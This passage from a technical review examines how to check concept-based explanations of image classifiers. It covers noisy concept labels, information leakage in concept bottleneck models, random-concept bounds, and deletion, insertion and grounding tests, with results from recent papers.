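The value of the guarantee depends on the loss, and Li and Huai use three. Discriminability compares the image's similarity to its selected concepts with its similarity to the concepts of other classes. Coverage measures how well the selected concepts represent the full list for the class, and diversity measures how much they differ from one another. An embedding model supplies all the similarities, and nobody checks whether a concept is in the image. Coverage and diversity don't depend on the image once the concepts have been selected.

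Adding a concept never increases any of these losses, even if the concept isn't present. A false "flashing light" label on an ambulance can therefore help satisfy the guarantee. The method limits false labels indirectly, by keeping the threshold as strict as the three losses allow, but it doesn't guarantee any particular false-label rate.

The reported discriminability values are also hard to reconcile with the formula. CLIP's similarities vary little between phrases, so with ten classes and equally long lists, the loss should be about 0.89 even when every candidate is kept. Li and Huai report 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but they may have scaled the scores differently in their experiments.

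A team with human labels could use the same procedure with a more useful loss, such as the share of concepts present in each image that the method misses. With 300 calibration images and a target of 10%, the team would have to choose a threshold that keeps the average loss on those images at or below 9.7%. The expected loss on a new image would then be at most 10%.

Even this would not guarantee anything about a particular image. An average miss rate of 10% could mean that the labeller misses nothing in nine images out of ten and everything in the tenth. It could also mean that the labeller finds every wheel but never a flashing light, if lights are rare enough. A guarantee for lights on ambulances requires calibrating on ambulances with lights, which again takes enough human-labelled examples.

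### Training on wrong labels

A concept bottleneck model learns from its labels, so wrong labels on some images can cause errors on others. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* by flipping a random share of the concept labels in training.

| Labels flipped | Birds: concept accuracy | Birds: species accuracy | Animals: class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
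| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 41.9% |

On the bird dataset, concept accuracy remains fairly high even when the model can barely identify species, because always answering "absent" would score about 80%. Flipping 20% of the labels is also a severe change. Only 20% of the original labels are "present", so half of the "present" labels after flipping are false.

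Park and colleagues found that the damage was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts, which they call susceptible. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% on these concepts and 98.6% on the rest. They suggest that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, but the base rate may be a simpler explanation. They introduce the susceptible set by studying a single species, and a similar share of the concepts, about 20%, are present in a typical species. If the susceptible concepts are mostly the present ones, the model trained on noisy labels has learned to predict "absent" when uncertain, and its recall has dropped sharply.

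Their main remedy during training is sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for network weights that still work when changed slightly. It raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% with 20% of labels flipped, and from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40% flipped. Having a person correct the five least certain concepts in each image helped much more, raising accuracy from 50.4% to 71.2% with 20% flipped. This is realistic for a few difficult images but not for a million. With 40% flipped, correcting every concept raised accuracy to only 53.1%, because the model had also learned the wrong links between concepts and species.

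Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, changed the training loss instead. At each step, the model predicts the concepts and learns from a label only if its prediction differs from that label. They also tested more realistic noise on the bird images, flipping 10% of the labels annotators were most certain about and up to 40% of those they were least certain about.

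| Bottleneck model | Species accuracy, no added noise | Species accuracy, noisy | Concept AUC, no added noise | Concept AUC, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 75.3% | 73.3% | 0.937 | 0.876 |
| New loss | 80.0% | 79.3% | 0.952 | 0.913 |

The new loss clearly helps, but the theoretical explanation for it is only partly convincing. If the model gives a label a probability $\pi$, the ordinary loss pushes the model towards that label with strength $1-\pi$, and the new loss with strength $(1-\pi)^2$. For a label that the model already considers 90% likely, the push falls from 0.1 to 0.01. For a label that it considers 10% likely, as a wrong label often is, the push falls only from 0.9 to 0.81. The new loss therefore doesn't selectively reduce the push towards wrong labels. More likely, it helps by making the model less confident overall.

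Both teams mostly studied random label flips, whereas propagated labels tend to be wrong in consistent ways. If a labelling method marks a light on every ambulance, a network will probably learn that rule easily. The network could then classify ambulances well and agree with its training labels while its explanations are wrong. Park and colleagues leave noise in labels from language models to future work.

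### Birds with one changed attribute

Images that break the usual pattern can reveal this kind of error. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 images of birds from 33 CUB species, each with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of blue. A model that predicts crown colour from the crown itself should output yellow, while one that infers it from the species should output blue.

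An image generator made the pictures by producing two birds at once, the blue jay and another bird with a yellow crown, and keeping them similar during the early steps. A vision-language model then checked the results, and people reviewed a sample for every attribute. Volunteers later labelled the changed attribute correctly 94.0% of the time.

| Model trained on species-level labels | Accuracy on ordinary CUB concepts | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the old attribute |
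|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, stages trained together | 96.9% | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Bottleneck, stages trained independently | 96.7% | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 81.3% | 45.7% | 12.8% |

The two ordinary bottleneck models reported the old attribute more often than the new one that had replaced it, despite their 97% accuracy on CUB. Bader and colleagues describe all the models as worse than chance because they reported the new attribute less than half the time. That comparison is unfair to the concept embedding model, which also correctly stopped reporting the old attribute in 87.2% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

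The pictures are artificial, which may explain some of the errors. But Bader and colleagues used only species that a separate classifier recognised perfectly in generated pictures, so the style didn't make the birds unrecognisable. The selection also favoured attributes that a vision-language model could identify confidently, so harder attributes might give worse results.

Training on the original labels of individual photographs reduced the reliance on species but did not eliminate it. The jointly trained model predicted the old attribute in 32.9% of pictures instead of 46.0%, but it also predicted the new one less often, in 27.1%. The photograph-level labels are noisier than the species-level ones. Across the 17 attributes compared, only 57.5% of the labels marked "present" at the species level were also marked "present" for the individual photograph.

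CLIP and similar models were tested differently. They chose one attribute from a list, where guessing would be right 9.3% of the time. The best model chose the new attribute in 46.8% of pictures, compared with 92.4% for people. The models chose the old attribute in 18% to 27% of pictures, two to three times as often as guessing would. General training on images and text therefore reduces but does not remove the tendency to copy attributes from the species.

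An auditor can look for the same fault without generating pictures. The propagated labels divide the collection into four groups: ambulances with and without a reported light, and vans with and without one. Checking 75 images from each group takes 300 human labels. Weighting the results by group size gives separate error rates for ambulances and vans. A method that infers lights from the type of vehicle will make many of its mistakes in two of the groups, because it will report lights on ambulances that have none and miss lights on vans.

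## Testing whether the explanation still describes the model

A concept label can be correct for every image and still explain nothing about the classifier. For example, nearly all the sharks in a set of photographs may be in the sea, so the label "water" is correct and strongly associated with the prediction "shark". One classifier might recognise sharks by their fins and ignore the water, and another might do the opposite. If both give the same answers on the labelled photographs, an auditor gets the same table of concepts and predictions for both, and the same Cramér's V. To tell them apart, the auditor needs either photographs that show sharks and water separately, such as a shark on a dock or an empty sea, or a test that changes the image or the classifier's internal state.

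SECA's labels partly test whether the explanation still describes the model, because workers label only what the saliency map highlights. If the map is right, "water" appears in the table for the second classifier but not the first. But a map can also highlight the water around a shark because the shark's outline matters, and workers will then write "water". *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that saliency maps can be independent of the model they are meant to explain. SECA did recover the biases its developers had planted, so the maps worked in that case, but with an ordinary classifier there is no known answer to check against.

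Extending such labels to new images can also change their meaning. A nearest-neighbour method copies "water" from one shark photograph to another because the two look alike, even if the classifier's saliency map highlights the water only in the first. To keep the original meaning, a team also has to compute a saliency map for each new image, which requires no human work.

### Scores from a different network

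A CLIP score for "flashing light" depends on what CLIP represents, and the ambulance classifier may represent something else. An outside embedding may label the images better, as it did for the dogs and toy cars in Zhao and colleagues' road scenes. But a probe on the classifier's own activations is better evidence of what the classifier could use.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested what happens when the concept labels come from elsewhere. They used drawings of objects that varied in shape, colour and texture, with the true concepts known for each drawing. They froze a trained network, fitted a concept layer to its activations, and trained a classifier on the concept scores to sort the drawings into 36 classes. They then replaced that classifier with one that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes, which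 sorts the drawings correctly only if the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Class accuracy, learned rule | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of drawing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, visually different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
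| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned rule hid every failure because it adapted to whatever the scores contained. Errors that depended on the picture's content did far more harm than random errors, which did little. Grounding DINO often failed to find concepts that were there, despite its 85% accuracy. Most concepts are presumably absent from any one drawing, so missing the present ones lowers accuracy only slightly. Drawings on a white background are unlike the photographs these models were trained on, so the damage may be smaller on ordinary images.

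Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring how strongly the labelling errors correlate with the network's activations. Grounding DINO scored best of the three labelling models, with the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3). But it was by far the worst under the correct rule, so the correlation is not a safe way to choose between labelling models.

Their check for seed images borrowed from another dataset is more useful. They train a simple classifier to distinguish the activations of the seed images from those of the target images. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the distance between the two sets is about $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it makes no errors. Across their sets of drawings, this distance correlated above 0.9 with the loss of concept accuracy, and measuring the distance requires no concept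 labels for the target images.

### Class information hidden in concept scores

A learned rule can succeed with poor concepts because of leakage. Suppose a bottleneck model gives "flashing light" a score of 0.95 on ambulances with a light and 0.85 on vans with one. Both scores mean "present", but the second stage can use the difference to predict the class.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines two kinds of leakage using mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C_i$ be the true label of concept $i$, $\hat C_i$ the model's representation of it, and $Y$ the class. Task leakage means that the representation reveals more about the class than the true label does:

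$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

Inter-concept leakage occurs when the predicted score $\hat C_i$ for concept $i$ contains more information about another concept $j$ than the true label $C_i$ does, so that $I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$. For example, a score for "red cross" would leak if it also encoded whether a light is flashing.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated task leakage with toy data whose concept labels contained no information about the class. A model that predicted the class from continuous concept scores was still accurate. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 reduced accuracy to about 50%, as expected with uninformative labels.

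Rounding concept scores to yes or no lowers accuracy only slightly on some real datasets. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, bottleneck models with continuous scores classified bird species with 67.5% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for models with yes-or-no concepts. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 39.3% and 38.0%. But rounding removes only the information in the decimals, so a model that marks a light on every ambulance still leaks the class through its yes-or-no scores.

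### Random concepts with high accuracy

With enough concepts, the names hardly matter. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved this for a concept layer made of random numbers. Suppose a network represents an image by $d$ numbers $z$, and a linear classifier computes a class score from them with weights $w$. A second linear classifier, which receives only $k$ random combinations of those numbers, can approximate the score with an expected squared error of at most

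$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k<d,$$

and no error at all for $k \geq d$. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of $z$ in any direction. For a network with 2,048 internal numbers, 1,024 random "concepts" halve the bound and 2,048 bring the error to zero. Label-free CBM's list for ImageNet has more than twice that many.

Experiments agree with the theorem. On CIFAR-100, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that as they added random concepts to a bottleneck, its accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Bottlenecks of real concepts did only marginally better than random ones of the same size. Fewer than $d$ concepts can be enough, because a network's activations often vary along far fewer than $d$ independent directions.

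The nonlinear concept layer that Tapli and colleagues recommend makes accuracy depend more on the concept words, but it doesn't solve the problem. Replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 from about 85% to roughly 60%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes.

Srivastava and colleagues instead limit how many concepts each decision may use. They measure this by the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per class, which they call the number of effective concepts, and compare models at a limit of five. With five random concepts and 2,048 internal numbers, the bound falls by only 0.2%. A real model can choose a different five for each class from a long list, so it has more freedom than the theorem suggests. At this limit their model beat earlier ones by 4 to 51 percentage points, but its smallest lead was only 0.45 points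 when averaged over several limits. Short explanations therefore distinguish the models much better, and people can also read them.

It is safer to keep the full list of concepts and limit how many each class uses than to shorten the list. In simulations, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) generally found higher estimated leakage with 50 concepts than with more. One explanation is that a model with too few concepts has to encode other useful information in them.

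Another test removes the most influential concepts one by one. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that a model with random concepts lost accuracy more slowly than models with real concepts, because information is spread across all the random concepts. A slow decline is therefore a warning sign of leakage, but real concepts that overlap, such as "flashing light" and "blue light", would also slow the decline.

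### Removing and inserting parts of the image

These leakage tests apply to bottleneck models. For an existing classifier, an auditor can hide the part of the photograph that shows a concept and see whether the prediction changes.

HU-MCD, a method by Grobrügge and colleagues, finds concepts in a classifier's own representation. It cuts each image into segments and groups segments with similar activations into concepts. Each group defines a small subspace of the activations. Only a linear layer follows these activations, so the class score is exactly the sum of the subspaces' contributions and a remainder that no concept covers. A concept's importance in an image is the size of its contribution.

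They tested the ranking on 500 photographs from ten ImageNet classes:

1. In the deletion test, they hid the most important concept in each photograph, then the next, and recorded the classifier's accuracy after each step.
2. In the insertion test, they started with everything hidden and revealed the concepts in the same order.
3. They plotted accuracy against the share of pixels hidden, so that a method could not win simply by choosing large regions.

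A good ranking makes accuracy fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test. HU-MCD did better than two earlier methods, ACE and MCD, in both tests, although its lead over MCD was smaller for insertion. ACE was close to random in the insertion test. The evaluation used only concepts found in at least 75% of the images, so it provides little evidence about rare ones.

Hiding a region tests whether the prediction depends on it, while revealing only that region tests whether it is enough for the prediction. If a shark's fin and the water are each enough for the prediction "shark", hiding the water changes nothing, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the classifier does not use it. Revealing only the water would show that it does. Neither test can show which property of a region matters. For the water, it might be the colour, the texture or the outline it gives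 the shark.

Hiding a region is also difficult because a grey patch is itself a visible shape, and filling the gap with plausible content can restore what was hidden. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore pass the mask through the network's layers along with the image, so that the network mostly ignores the hidden area. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object that no method is certain to delete one concept and leave the others intact. An altered image may also be unlike anything the classifier met in training, in which case its response is weak evidence of how it treats ordinary photographs.

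Kumar and Ahuja leave the image alone and check whether the explanation adds up to the classifier's output. They multiply each concept's activation by its stated importance, add the results for each class, and convert the totals into probabilities $\hat p_i$. The error is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-\hat p_i|,$$

where $p_i$ are the classifier's own probabilities. It runs from 0 to 1.

The first test applied the new measure and two older ones to explanations of known quality. One of the older measures trains a small network to rebuild the activations from the concepts. Under that measure, the top class matched the classifier's 9% of the time for a perfect explanation and 97.6% for a random one. The new measure ranked the explanations correctly. It also showed that checking only the top class can miss errors. When the concepts were right but their importances were random, the top class matched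 97.5% of the time, although the error was 0.86.

They then tested seven methods with five concepts per class. Sparse autoencoders had the lowest error, 0.195, followed by HU-MCD with 0.384 and MCD with 0.426. The other four had errors between 0.63 and 0.93. With more concepts, MCD had a lower error than HU-MCD, a result the deletion test had not suggested.

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. That verdict is strict, since most of the methods find concepts separately for each class and were not built to reproduce the scores of the other classes. The measure also covers only the last layer. A low error doesn't prove that the model uses a concept, because "water" can predict the "shark" score well in photographs where the two always occur together.

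### Correcting concept values

In a bottleneck model, an auditor can set a concept such as "flashing light" to its true value and recompute the prediction. If the second stage uses the concepts as named, correcting wrong values should improve accuracy. If accuracy falls when every value is correct, the second stage was using other information in the concept scores.

To run the test, the auditor has to insert a true value for the concept. Label-free CBM's scores are continuous similarities, so the auditor has to decide which score means "present", and a poor choice can lower accuracy by itself. In a latent-class model, correcting one concept also changes the predictions for others, so the auditor has to hold those fixed to measure the effect of the light alone.

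Correcting a concept value tests only the step from concepts to class. The class prediction may change as it should when "flashing light" is corrected, even if the model predicted the original value from the shape of the van. An ordinary classifier has no concept values to correct. The nearest equivalent is to shift its activations along a concept vector, as in TCAV, but a large shift can produce activations that no real photograph would.

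### Checking where a concept is read

Sinha and Zhang describe a study in which bottleneck models still predicted concepts after the relevant part of the image was covered. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces EA-CBM, a model built to prevent this, and tests it in two ways.

The location test makes a saliency map for a concept's score and centres a 90 × 90 pixel window on the brightest point. If the window touches the region people marked for the concept, it counts as a hit. This is lenient because the window covers 16% of the image, so a peak on a neighbouring part can pass.

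The removal test covers up the marked region and, separately, up to two areas of about the same size elsewhere on the object. It counts how often the concept score falls more when the marked region is covered than when another area is. If the score didn't depend on the marked region, this would happen about half the time.

EA-CBM uses marked regions in two parts of its training. The first trains the model to take its evidence for each concept from that concept's region, and the second rewards the model when the concept's score falls after the region is disturbed. The table shows single runs with neither part, with only the first, and with both, on object parts (PACO-LVIS), drawn birds (FunnyBirds) and real birds (CUB).

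| Dataset | Training on regions | Location hits | Removal test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS | none | 39.9% | 57.1% |
| | location only | 82.9% | 61.3% |
| | both | 83.6% | 78.2% |
| FunnyBirds | none | 33.2% | 92.9% |
| | location only | 99.6% | 93.9% |
| | both | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| CUB | none | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| | location only | 98.2% | 66.6% |
| | both | 98.4% | 96.1% |

Concept accuracy hardly changed between these versions, so it could not have revealed the difference. The location test can also mislead. On CUB, training on location raised the hits from 18% to 98% but did not change the removal result. This is possible because a deep network can carry information from the rest of the picture to the right spot on the map. On FunnyBirds, the version not trained on location failed the location test although its scores depended on the right parts. The removal test is therefore the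 better evidence, with the usual doubts about covering parts of an image.

Even when a concept is read from the right part of the image, it may capture the wrong property, such as the shape of a bird's crown instead of its colour. Neither test suits concepts that aren't tied to a particular region, such as fog or darkness.

Marking regions need not take much human work. With regions marked on 200 training photographs of birds and concept labels on all 3,994, location hits on CUB rose from 17.8% to 81.7%. With both regions and concept labels limited to those 200 photographs, hits reached 85.5%, but mean average precision for the concepts was 23.0% instead of 32.0%. A seed set of 300 images with boxes could therefore make it easier to train a new model to locate concepts than to detect whether they are present. That model would still be a new classifier, so passing these tests would not validate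 an explanation of the old one.
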